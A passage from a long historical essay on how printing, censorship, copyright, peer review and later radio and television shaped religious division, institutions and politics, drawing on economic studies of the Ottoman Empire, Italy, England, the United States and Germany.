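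Both accounts can be true, because the shogunate had little reason to stop people learning routine facts such as distances, prices and the incomes of lords. Readers could agree on these facts but had no safe way to find out what others thought of the government.

Christianity in Japan allows a closer comparison with Germany. Jesuit missionaries arrived in 1549, when rival lords ruled the country, and several lords on the southern island of Kyushu converted and protected them. From 1590 the Jesuits printed catechisms and devotional works in Japanese, and by the early seventeenth century Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. But the Tokugawa family had defeated its rivals in 1600, and in 1614 it banned the religion throughout Japan. The missionaries shipped their press to Macau, and the remaining believers practiced in secret. After 1614 no Japanese lord could protect Christians against the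 shogun, as Saxony's ruler could protect Protestants against the emperor. The Jesuits also depended on foreign priests and money, which made their church easier to destroy than Luther's.

### The Ottoman Empire: religious division without a Muslim press

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. Muslims did not print there until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III licensed an official, İbrahim Müteferrika, to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script. Many histories attribute the delay to a 1485 decree in which Sultan Bayezid II supposedly banned printing on pain of death.

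Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, offer an economic explanation that does not depend on that decree. (Rubin is the economist who compared Protestant and Catholic cities.) They reject the idea that the Ottomans simply disliked new technology, since their soldiers adopted firearms within decades. Instead, they argue that a ruler asks what a technology will do to his income:

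ruler's revenue = what the economy can spare × the share the ruler can collect

The ruler's share depends on his legitimacy, because people who think he has a right to rule are less likely to evade taxes or revolt. Ottoman sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, whose leader they appointed. In the sixteenth century one chief jurist, Ebu's-su'ud, ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth, could lawfully be as much as half. The scholars' authority came partly from their control of teaching. A student normally learned a text by reading it aloud to a teacher, who then certified that he understood it. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars.

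Suppose the economy produces a surplus of 100 and the sultan collects 20 percent, giving him 20. If printing raises the surplus to 110 but weakens the scholars so much that his share falls to 17 percent, he receives 18.7 and is better off without it. If he has other supporters and his share falls only to 19 percent, he receives 20.9 and should allow it. Firearms raised both the surplus and his share, since they helped him conquer land and collect taxes.

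In the full model, a ruler can also permit only some uses of a technology. The variable θ measures how far people may use it, with 1 meaning not at all. The surplus grows in proportion to θ, while the ruler's share changes by a factor of e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology damages his legitimacy. In that case, his revenue is highest at θ = −1/γ. If γ is −0.5, he permits use up to θ = 2 and forbids anything beyond it. If γ is −1.5, the best value is below 1, so he bans the technology completely.

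Coşgel and colleagues think European rulers had less to lose from printing because they had begun to rely less on the Church well before Gutenberg. If one European ruler expelled a printer, the printer could also move to another's territory, which made bans hard to enforce. By the eighteenth century, Ottoman religious scholars had lost much of their reputation, and the sultans relied more on provincial notables. Müteferrika's license still excluded religious subjects, and the sultan appointed scholars to check his texts.

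Historians have challenged the story of the ban. A Turkish journal article mentioned the decree in 1911, but in 1916 a critic pointed out that the Ottoman archives had no decrees from before 1553, and nobody has produced the decree since. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) cites John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that an early report of a ban referred only to non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the rumor to early modern Europeans who wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and later historians repeated it. Schwartz also criticizes scholars who doubt the ban but still assume that print should have transformed Ottoman society as it supposedly transformed Europe.

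Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decree may be a myth, but argue that some severe restriction must have existed. They note that the sultan's permission compared printing to a bride who would be unveiled and not hidden again, and that before the eighteenth century all the printed Arabic-script books in the empire were imports. This is suggestive, but the lack of local books could also reflect a lack of buyers. Müteferrika published only 17 books, and others added 16 by the end of the century. Strong demand held back by a ban would probably have produced more, although the license excluded the religious books most likely to sell. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century. Readers who could already get the books they wanted from copyists had less need of a press. In Cairo, according to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*,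 a long-established manuscript trade continued alongside government printing from the 1820s and commercial presses from the 1850s.

The economic model is coherent, but it is applied to the case it was built to explain. It doesn't measure how much legitimacy the scholars provided or how much the sultan would have lost by allowing printing. A better test would use the model to predict which other rulers restricted printing, and when.

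Muslims in the Ottoman Empire and Iran divided along religious lines without a printing press. In 1501 Shah Ismail made Shia Islam the official religion of Iran. The Ottoman sultans defended Sunni Islam, persecuted Ismail's followers in Anatolia and fought Iran repeatedly until 1639. Preachers, poets and handwritten texts spread the rival doctrines, and each doctrine had the support of an army. This happened in the same decades as the Reformation and shows that religious division on that scale did not require print.

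### Comparing the cases

| Place and period | Technology | Control of presses | Rival authorities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 16th century | Metal type | Private shops in many territories | Princes and cities protected dissenters | Lasting split between churches |
| France, 16th century | Metal type | Private shops, mainly in Paris and Lyon | Geneva, and nobles and towns during the wars | Civil war, Catholic majority |
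| England, 16th century | Metal type | London shops near the Crown | Mostly exiles abroad | Religious change led by the Crown |
| China, 10th to 19th centuries | Mostly woodblock | State, temples and commercial publishers | Few lasting ones after 1400 | Common curriculum alongside dissent |
| Korea, 15th to 17th centuries | Metal type and woodblock | Mostly the state | Court factions | Common canon, bitter disputes |
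| Japan, after 1614 | Mostly woodblock | Commercial publishers under censorship | None able to defy the shogun | Common practical knowledge, Christianity in hiding |
| Ottoman Empire, before 1727 | Manuscripts for Muslims | Non-Muslim minorities | Shia Iran | Religious division without Muslim printing |

China and Japan printed for centuries without dividing into rival churches, so print does not always split a population. The Ottoman case shows that a population can also split without print. The table suggests that dissent in print lasted longest where a ruler or city protected the dissenters.

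The comparison can't show that protection was the cause. Even if each of the four features in the table had only two possible values, they could combine in sixteen ways, and there are only seven cases. The societies also differed in many other ways. The medieval Catholic Church claimed to be the only true one, whereas Chinese families commonly used Buddhist, Daoist and Confucian rites together, so a new teaching did not have to replace the old. Educated people across China could read the same written language, while European printers who switched from Latin to local languages divided their readers. And the East Asian cases are not independent, because Korea and Japan took both printing and much of their learning from China.

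Knowing who won can also bias the choice of who counts as a rival authority. French nobles protected Protestants partly because there were already many to protect, and printed books had helped convert some of them.

Changes within a single place are better evidence, because its language, readers and technology stay much the same. Hall studied two more changes of side in Lyon. From 1589 the city's presses printed works supporting the Catholic League, which was fighting the king, and after Lyon returned to the Crown in February 1594 they printed many royalist pamphlets. Benoist Rigaud and Jean Pillehotte, two of the city's leading publishers, worked under both regimes.

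## How institutions adapted to print, and how long it took

Lyon's publishers could change sides as soon as the city did, but governments, churches and scholars needed much longer to develop lasting ways of dealing with what the presses produced. The adaptation lag is the time from when a technology comes into wide use to when a working institution handles the problems it raised. For print, the lag could be two decades or nearly four centuries, depending on which problem and institution a researcher counts.

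### Guilds and the Index

Authorities tried to control the press almost from the start. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's home town, ordered scholars to examine German translations before anyone printed them.

In England, a trade guild handled much of the regulation of printing. London's scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers had formed it in 1403, long before William Caxton brought printing to England (in 1476, according to the Stationers' Company). In 1557 Queen Mary granted the guild a royal charter as the Stationers' Company and banned nearly everyone else from printing. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) explains that a member who wanted to publish a book had to get permission from the Company's wardens and enter the title in its register. No other member could then print it. The Company had its own court to punish offenders, and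 in December 1557 it fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without permission.

The charter's preamble complained of "seditious and heretical books", and some historians think Mary wanted the Company to act as her censor. Others think the stationers mainly wanted protection from competitors, which fits the evidence better. The guild had already asked for a charter in 1542, under Henry VIII. Mary granted one in 1557, but had to issue another proclamation against heretical books the next year. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Of about 1,600 titles that members registered between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty had a license from a bishop or other official. That share rose to 42 percent in the 1580s, but Company officers sometimes sold the illegal books they seized, and Barnard's *Introduction*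 to a history of the British book trade calls censorship in this period "usually ineffective."

Pope Paul IV issued the Catholic Church's first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, and the Council of Trent revised it in 1564. One part named heretics and banned everything they had written or would write. Another listed particular books by authors still in the Church, and a third dealt with anonymous works. People who read or kept a banned book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. The Church published the last edition of the Index in 1948 and abolished it in 1966.

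The Index was a response to the Reformation at least as much as to the press. Several of the books it banned had circulated freely for centuries. Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory in 1533 and liked it, but the Church was much more worried about dissent by 1616, when it condemned the theory.

### What the Index cost Italian scholarship

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure the damage censorship did to scholarship. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogs, and checked who appeared in the Index of Forbidden Books.

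Between 1470 and 1539, the median published scholar had 93 publications in Italy and 53 in Europe as a whole. By 1680 to 1749, the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European median was 51. The Church censored only 5 to 11 percent of the scholars in each period, but they were among the most prominent. Just before the Index, the median censored author had nearly thirteen times as many publications as the median author overall. By the last period, the ratio was about six. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that talented people increasingly chose safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics for church law.

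The decline could have had other causes, so they built a mathematical model of how knowledge passes between generations. Authors read the books they can find, keep the best ideas and try to improve on them. Printers then choose between "compliant" books, which the Church accepted, and "revolutionary" ones, which it might ban. The model's equations reduce to a simple rule:

next period's ratio = (1 − share censored) × (this period's ratio)²

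The ratio is the number of revolutionary books divided by the number of compliant ones. It is squared because the more common kind of book has two advantages. Printers already favor it, and it improves faster because authors can draw on more examples.

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that about 52 percent of books were revolutionary just before the Index, so the ratio of revolutionary books to others was 52 to 48, or 1.08. Squaring this gives 1.17, which means that without censorship the revolutionary share would have risen to 54 percent in the next seventy years. If the Church removes 18 percent of revolutionary books, as they estimate it did, the ratio becomes 0.82 × 1.17, or 0.96, and the share falls to 49 percent. The gap then widens, and by the period 1680 to 1749 the share is 29 percent with censorship and 62 percent without it.

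They conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in that last period. Other versions of the model gave 27 to 59 percent. The average rises from 4.2 to 6.0 in the model, which on a logarithmic scale means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the effect comes from people moving into safer subjects. Italy's economic decline has about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

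We should be cautious about an effect that large because it depends on the two kinds of book having been almost evenly matched. If revolutionary books had started at 56 percent, the same rule would have raised their share to 57 percent despite the censorship. Blasutto and de la Croix inferred the shares from how many scholars the Church censored and how much scholars published, and nobody checked them by sorting the books into the two kinds. Their count of publications also includes later editions, so a ban on reprinting an author lowers his total even if his ideas still spread. They tested the model by predicting British publications and came fairly close, but they assumed that Britain had no censorship, when England licensed books for much of the period.

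The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Sascha Becker and two colleagues, who counted books printed in different cities, also found that Catholic censorship reduced output, as did another team that studied Venetian publishers. The Index probably helped keep Italians in agreement on doctrine but also made it harder for them to find out where that doctrine was wrong.

### The end of licensing in England

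English press control broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that had enforced the printing rules. *The end of censorship* (Clegg, 2009) quotes the historian David Cressy's count of 2,177 titles in 1641 and 4,188 in 1642, the most in any year before the eighteenth century. Rutgers University Libraries' *Pamphlet Wars* gives a slightly lower figure of 2,042 for 1641, more than three times the number for 1639. The London bookseller George Thomason tried to collect everything as it came out and had about 22,000 items after two decades.

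Most historians attribute the surge to the end of censorship, but D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have questioned this. King and Parliament were heading for civil war, which began in 1642, and people would have wanted news and arguments with or without censorship. Counting titles can also exaggerate the growth in printing. A printer who produces 50 pamphlets of eight pages each instead of one 400-page book uses the same amount of type and paper but adds 49 more titles to the count.

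Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II blamed the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" for the rebellion and pressed for the Licensing Act of 1662, which again required official approval before printing. It lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and expired for good in 1695.

The House of Commons let the Licensing Act expire for mostly practical reasons, not because its members had come to believe in free speech. On April 17, 1695, it approved a list of eighteen objections. Members complained that the act had not stopped seditious books. Customs officers could not open a package of imported books until a stationer and a learned man chosen by the bishops arrived, and wet books might rot in the meantime. The Stationers' Company held a monopoly on most of the classics, so scholars had to buy bad editions at high prices. The act also banned "offensive"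 books without defining the word, and members pointed out how differently James II, the recently deposed Catholic king, might have applied it.

Edward Clarke, the member who presented the list, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke. Many of the objections follow a commentary Locke wrote in 1694, according to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008). Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers."

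The government could still prosecute authors and printers after publication. Barber (2013), in *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?*, argues that the end of licensing began a period of political and religious turbulence in which opponents of the press lobbied enthusiastically for prosecutions. Parliament had ended licensing, which worked badly, before anyone agreed on what should replace it.

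### Copyright

The end of licensing also removed the legal backing for the stationers' monopoly, and the stationers spent years asking Parliament to restore it. In December 1709 a group of them complained that rivals were ruining them by reprinting their books. Parliament responded in April 1710 by passing the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law.

Parliament gave the stationers less than they wanted. The first draft of the bill treated a book as property like any other, with no time limit. Members changed the title from "Securing the Property of Copies in Books" to "the Encouragement of Learning". They also limited the right to print a new book to fourteen years, after which it returned to the author, if still alive, for another fourteen. Books already in print got a single term of 21 years. Anyone, including an author, could now own a copyright, so the Company lost its exclusive position.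 Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008) interprets the law as a bargain that gave writers and publishers a temporary monopoly in return for producing useful books.

The law was badly drafted. One clause was meant to protect people whose books the Company's clerk refused to register, but its wording protected the clerk instead. The law also did not cover Ireland, so printers there could keep reprinting London books.

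Copyright is the clearest response to print. A scribe needed about as long to make the second copy of a book as the first, so a rival scribe had little advantage. A printer paid to set the type before selling anything, and a competitor could wait to see which books sold and then reprint only those. Venice recognized this problem in 1469, when it gave its first printer, Johann of Speyer, a five-year monopoly on printing in the city. Copyright also let publishers take legal action against the pirated and altered editions that Johns described, although it did not guarantee that their own editions were accurate.

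### Peace between rival churches

Licensing and the Index both relied on an authority to decide which beliefs were acceptable. Where no church could defeat the others, rulers eventually agreed on rules for living with disagreement.

The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The peace gave Calvinists no protection, and Catholics and Lutherans still disputed what should happen when a bishop converted. Even so, the Empire avoided a general religious war for 63 years. The right to leave tended to reduce disagreement within each territory while preserving the differences between territories.

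France tried to keep the Catholic and Protestant churches in one kingdom. The Edict of Nantes (1598) named the places where Protestants could worship, opened public offices to them and created courts with judges of both faiths. It also let them openly print and sell their religious books, but only in the towns where they could worship in public. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, after 87 years, and well over 100,000 Protestants fled.

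The Peace of Westphalia (1648) ended the Thirty Years' War, which had killed several million people in the Holy Roman Empire. It added Calvinism to the permitted faiths and largely restored each church to the position it had held on January 1, 1624. A prince who converted could no longer force his subjects to follow. When a religious question came before the Empire's assembly, Catholic and Protestant members met separately and had to negotiate an agreement, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller.

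England's Toleration Act (1689) let most Protestants outside the official church worship freely if they took an oath of loyalty. It excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity, and it did not give Protestant dissenters equal access to public office.

These settlements rebuilt a limited part of shared belief without restoring a common doctrine. They gave people some agreement on which sources could settle a dispute. A Lutheran and a Catholic in 1650 disagreed about the Mass as much as their great-grandparents had, but in the Empire they could now accept the same treaty, and the same date in 1624, as the way to decide who owned a church building.

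Print was probably not the main cause of these religious compromises. In Bohemia, followers of the preacher Jan Hus fought Catholic armies from 1419. In 1436, before Gutenberg had a working press, the two sides reached an agreement that let Hus's followers keep their own form of communion. There and in sixteenth-century Germany, the two sides compromised because neither could win outright. If Eisenstein is right that print made religious divisions harder to mend, print may have made such compromises necessary more often, but the rulers who signed them were responding to war.

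### Finding a book among too many

Scholars also had to cope with the number of books. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner published the *Bibliotheca universalis*, a catalog meant to cover every known author in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. In his preface he complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and asked kings and scholars to do something about it. McMahon notes that the catalog was itself so large that readers needed a second work to search it by subject, and Gesner never finished that second work. Blair, in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes the French scholar Adrien Baillet, who still feared in 1685 that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome.

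*Too Much to Know* (Blair, 2011) shows that scholars complained of having too many books in ancient and medieval times, before print. To cope, they used collections of summaries and extracts, and from the thirteenth century they made alphabetical indexes. Print spread both the problem and these tools to many more people. Reference books sold well enough for printers to keep issuing larger editions, adding outlines of the contents and several kinds of index so that readers could consult the relevant part and skip the rest.

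This kind of adaptation was gradual. It required no law or war, and each edition could improve on the last. Indexes and catalogs helped readers find competing claims but did little to help them decide which to believe.

### How the Royal Society came to review papers

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, is the usual example of an institution that did help. As Johns showed, its members registered discoveries and relied on selected colleagues to report on new books. In 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, now the longest-running scientific journal. Many writers date peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before publication, to that year.

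Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, show that this is wrong. Oldenburg ran the journal as a private business. He gathered material from his letters with scholars across Europe and normally relied on his own judgment about what to print. The Society had a separate right to license books, but it seems to have worried more about its reputation than about errors. When Robert Hooke refused to cut some of his speculations from *Micrographia*, his 1665 book on what he had seen through a microscope, the Society made him add a disclaimer. It refused a license only once, as far as the records show.

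The Society took control of the journal only after a public embarrassment. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor whom it had rejected as a member, published a book mocking papers from the journal's first 86 years. One paper described how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading in up to the neck with a clay pot over the head and pulling the birds under by their feet. In 1752 the Society made a committee responsible for choosing papers. Its members read summaries and voted in secret, without discussion, so that critics could not blame any one person for its choices.

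The committee published papers whose topic it found important or whose treatment it found good, but it did not certify that they were true. From 1752 until 1957, each part of the journal carried a notice that the Society would never "give their opinion, as a body" on any scientific subject. Around 1800, the committee accepted about 65 percent of the papers that members had heard at meetings.

Regular refereeing followed another round of criticism. In 1830 two members, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, attacked how the committee made decisions. Granville argued that science had become too specialized for 21 people to judge all of it. The committee had been able to consult other members since 1752 but had recorded doing so only a few times. According to Ferlier's *Referee Reports*, the Society began structured refereeing in December 1831, and written reports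 survive from 1832 onward. At first, two referees had to agree on a joint report, and the Society published the favorable ones. It abandoned both practices within a year, partly because referees disagreed, and referees then reported separately and in confidence.

By the 1850s the *Transactions* was publishing only about 30 percent of the papers the Society received. Referees now had some influence over scientists' reputations and the Society's budget. In 1894 the Society began asking them whether an author could manage with fewer illustrations, because printing costs had soared. Most scientific journals did not adopt refereeing until the later twentieth century, and the term "peer review" dates only from the early 1970s.

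Moxham and Fyfe conclude that the Royal Society's committees and referees were "only intermittently concerned" with whether research was reliable. The Royal Society (2020) argues that refereeing nevertheless helped make its editorial system more trustworthy. Both could be right, since a society that wants to avoid ridicule has a reason to reject bad papers. But the surviving reports record referees' opinions of papers, not whether the papers turned out to be correct.

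The journal could hardly have existed in this form without print, but the review system had more immediate causes, including satire, specialization and the price of engravings.

### Measuring the lags

Counting every response from 1450, when Gutenberg set up his press, gives these lags:

| Response | Year | Years from 1450 | Years from 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesner's catalog of books | 1545 | 95 | 45 |
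| Peace of Augsburg | 1555 | 105 | 55 |
| Stationers' charter | 1557 | 107 | 57 |
| Roman Index | 1559 | 109 | 59 |
| Edict of Nantes | 1598 | 148 | 98 |
| Peace of Westphalia | 1648 | 198 | 148 |
| *Philosophical Transactions* | 1665 | 215 | 165 |
| Toleration Act | 1689 | 239 | 189 |
| End of English licensing | 1695 | 245 | 195 |
| Statute of Anne | 1710 | 260 | 210 |
| Royal Society's committee | 1752 | 302 | 252 |
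| Regular written refereeing | 1832 | 382 | 332 |

The year 1500 is arguably a better starting point, because the definition of the lag refers to wide use and most of Europe's largest cities had a press by then. For England, one could also start with Caxton in 1476, which makes the lag 81 years for the Stationers' charter and 234 for copyright. If the problem was religious division, the count should perhaps start with Luther's theses in 1517, which makes the lag 38 years for the Peace of Augsburg and 42 for the Index.

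The choice of end date matters even more. For most of these problems, someone had tried a solution much earlier:

| Problem | Early response | Years from 1450 | Later response | Years from 1450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized reprints | Venetian monopoly, 1469 | 19 | Statute of Anne, 1710 | 260 |
| Forbidden ideas | Censorship in Mainz, 1485 | 35 | Roman Index, 1559 | 109 |
| Too many books | Johannes Trithemius's printed list of church writers, 1494 | 44 | Gesner's catalog, 1545 | 95 |
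| Rival churches | Swiss peace of Kappel, 1531 | 81 | Peace of Westphalia, 1648 | 198 |
| Doubtful scientific reports | *Philosophical Transactions*, 1665 | 215 | Regular written refereeing, 1832 | 382 |

Europeans usually made their first attempts to respond within a century, but most of the lags are about two centuries or more if measured to the later versions. The definition requires a *working* institution, and people at the time would have disagreed about which ones worked. The Index lasted 407 years and served the Church's purposes for many of them, though Galileo is unlikely to have considered it a solution. The Peace of Augsburg held for 63 years, until one of the worst wars in European history began. English licensing appears in the record both when the authorities imposed it and when they gave it up, but these can't both be the successful adaptation to the same problem.

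The list also leaves out failures. Historians remember the Statute of Anne because later laws built on it. If they had recorded every abandoned scheme for managing the press, they would find many problems that no institution ever solved, and the lag for those problems would have no end date.

The length of a lag is also a poor guide to how long an institution takes to build. The Royal Society left its journal to individual editors for 87 years, then created a committee within about a year of Hill's attack. English publishers got a copyright law fifteen years after they lost their monopoly. In both cases, the people who could act had no strong reason to do so for most of the time between Gutenberg and the change.

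## What newspapers, radio and television did: natural experiments

Institutions took decades or centuries to adapt to print, but radio and television each reached most American homes within about 15 years. The share of households with a radio rose from almost zero in the early 1920s to about 80 percent in the late 1930s, and television spread even faster after the Second World War. This speed makes their effects easier to study, because when one county got a television station a few years before a similar county, little else had time to change, and researchers can compare how the two voted.

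### Television and Congress

Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, studied about 2,900 American counties from 1940 to 1967. Television reached large, rich cities first, so simply comparing counties with and without it would be misleading. But two interruptions to its spread had little to do with local politics. The government stopped the building of stations during the Second World War, and the Federal Communications Commission issued no new licenses from 1948 to 1952 while it decided how to allocate frequencies. Some towns got a station just before this freeze, while similar towns waited years.

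To measure extremism, the researchers used a standard score that places each member of the House of Representatives on a left-right scale according to how they voted. They gave each county its representative's score and calculated how far it was from the average:

relative polarization = distance between a county's score and the average score of all counties that year

If the average is 0.1, for example, a representative at 0.4 and another at −0.2 both count as 0.3. Campante and Hojman then compared changes in this distance between counties that had had television for longer and other counties in the same region. Each extra year of television reduced the distance by 0.0056. Over two decades that adds up to 0.11, about one standard deviation, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.04 to 0.18. The estimate was also negative in every group when they compared only counties of similar size, income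 or education.

The two-decade figure is an extrapolation, because most counties got television within about ten years of one another. A county that got television five years earlier would have a representative about 0.03 closer to the average, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Fewer sources or new voters

Campante and Hojman suggest two ways in which television could have made politicians more moderate. The first, which they call the variety effect, is that people's views move closer together when they have fewer and more similar sources. Television was much less varied than newspapers. In 1965 the average television market had three stations, and most of what they showed came from ABC, CBS or NBC, whose programs differed little and kept to mainstream opinion. Stations that viewers could receive from the next city usually carried the same programs.

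Suppose again that three people are at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and that each moves a third of the way toward whatever they read or watch. If each reads a newspaper that matches their opinion, nobody moves. If all three watch a station at 5, they end up at 3, 5 and 7, and the variance falls from 6 to 2.67. Politicians who want their votes then have a reason to move toward the center too.

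The second possibility, the composition effect, can occur without anyone changing their mind. Television takes less effort than a newspaper, so it can get people who had not voted before interested in politics. In the model, these people are mostly moderates, because people with strong views see a large difference between the candidates and vote anyway. The parties then compete for the new moderate voters. Under proportional representation, however, the model predicts that the parties would move further apart.

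Turnout helps separate the two explanations. The composition effect raises it by bringing in new voters, whereas the variety effect lowers it because people have less reason to vote when the parties are alike. Campante and Hojman found that television raised turnout in counties where few homes had owned a radio and lowered it where most had. Extremism fell fastest in the richest third of counties, by 0.0118 a year, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.0021 in the poorest third. People in the poorest counties were most likely to be new to political news, so the composition effect should have been strongest there. The researchers therefore think the variety effect explains most of the fall in extremism.

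That conclusion about citizens' beliefs rests on data about politicians' votes, and a representative might have become more moderate for some other reason, such as a new fear of looking extreme on camera. A single score for a county also hides any disagreement among its residents, much as a city's official church did in Rubin's study of the Reformation. Most of the twentieth-century fall in polarization in the House came before television, between the 1920s and the 1940s. Campante and Hojman think that radio and television amplified changes that had begun elsewhere in society, rather than causing the decline in the first place.

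The variety effect also depends on newspapers having left their readers' opinions largely unchanged. The economists Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson found some support for this by studying county elections just after a daily newspaper opened or closed. They focused on 1869 to 1928, when many papers openly supported a party. An additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, with most of the effect coming from the first paper in a town. But the arrival of a Republican or Democratic paper did not noticeably help its party, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a moderate effect. Perhaps people mostly bought papers they already agreed with, though vote shares can't show whether reading them made people more certain.

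### Local radio and network radio

Early American radio was almost as varied as the newspapers. In 1920s Chicago, for example, stations often catered to particular ethnic groups. NBC and CBS began building national networks in 1926 and 1927, and by the late 1940s almost every station belonged to one of four networks and shared much of its programming with other stations.

Campante and Hojman counted the radio stations in each county from 1932 to 1941, giving more weight to powerful ones. Where exposure to radio grew, representatives moved closer to the average. This link appeared only for network stations, as the variety effect would predict. The estimate for independent stations was close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the networks'. They also had no freeze to exploit for these years, and they call the radio result a correlation.

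Campante and Hojman later changed the emphasis of their explanation. In the published version, *Media and Polarization* (2013), they still attribute television's effect mainly to changes in citizens' views. But turnout rose where exposure to radio grew, which they take as a sign that radio also worked by bringing in new voters.

### What television did to local newspapers

The networks also changed what people read. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020), in *Media Competition and News Diets*, used the same licensing freeze to study 1,963 American newspapers between 1944 and 1964. When television arrived, a newspaper's circulation fell by 3.1 percent. They also measured the contents of four issues a year for 102 of the newspapers. The total number of stories fell by 6.6 percent and the number of local stories by 10.1 percent, while the number of national stories from the wire services hardly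 changed.

National television news reduced local reporting, and Angelucci and colleagues trace this to how newspapers made money. A newspaper sold local news, national news, sports and weather as a single product. Once people could get some of these from television, the package was worth less to readers and advertisers, so the publisher had less reason to pay for original reporting.

Voters in counties with television also became less likely to split their tickets by voting for one party's candidate for president and the other's for Congress. They may have known less about their local candidates and so judged them more by their national party. If so, television gave people in different towns more news in common but also divided neighbors more by party. That division would have mattered more after the parties moved apart.

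### Germany: one radio system under two governments

American networks kept to the mainstream partly because they wanted a large audience. In Germany the government decided what radio broadcast, and control of the government changed hands. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, divide the history of German radio into three periods:

- Until 1929, it carried music, lectures and other programs with almost no politics.
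- From 1929 to January 1933, it increasingly supported the elected government. Nazi politicians appeared on it only four times in the whole decade before Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933.
- After that date the Nazis controlled it. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933.

The researchers estimated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and bad reception. In 1930, each extra percentage point of households predicted to have a radio subscription reduced the Nazis' gain by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted 18.8 percent, and 0.217 × 18.8 is 4.1, so without radio the Nazis might have won 4.1 points more. In 1933 the effect had the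 opposite sign:

| Election | Whom radio supported | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The elected government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The government had put transmitters where they would reach the most people, so reception was better in and around big cities. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance to a large city and earlier voting. They also found that the signal did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Using the map of radio signals from any single year, they found that radio lowered the Nazi vote in 1930 and raised it in 1933. This reversal is even better evidence, because most other differences between districts, such as wealth or religion, could not have produced it. Their effect on the vote would have had to change direction just as Hitler took over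 the radio.

Violence is a possible exception. The police arrested Communist leaders before the 1933 election, and Nazis attacked their opponents' meetings. If such intimidation was worse in places with good radio reception, it accounts for part of the estimated effect of radio.

The Nazis' first radio campaign was less persuasive than the government's had been. Assuming four voters listened to each set, the government persuaded about 37 percent of the listeners it could have won over in 1930, and the Nazis persuaded about 10 percent in 1933. The Nazis' campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Talking people out of voting for a party is also easier than talking them into it, since they can just stay at home.

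Later in the 1930s, radio propaganda turned many Germans against their Jewish neighbors, but not everywhere. Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported from each city up to 1942, when most deportations still depended on denunciations by local people. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised deportations by 21 percent. The effect was largest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether residents had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. Among cities where a medieval Jewish community had lived without such attacks, those with better reception had fewer deportations, and their residents sent fewer anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

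The same national broadcasts therefore seem to have widened the differences between German towns. The backlash also suggests that radio changed some people's opinions. If it had only convinced anti-Semites that nobody would punish them, people in tolerant towns might have been no more willing to denounce Jews, but they should not have become less willing.

### Rwanda: broadcasts that called for killing

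In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority used radio to incite genocide against the Tutsi minority. Members of the Hutu Power movement founded the station RTLM in 1993, and it quickly became the most popular in the country. After the president's assassination in April 1994, Hutu extremists seized the government, and RTLM's broadcasters called on listeners to exterminate the Tutsis, whom they described as cockroaches. At least 500,000 Tutsis had died by late July, when a Tutsi-led rebel army won the war.

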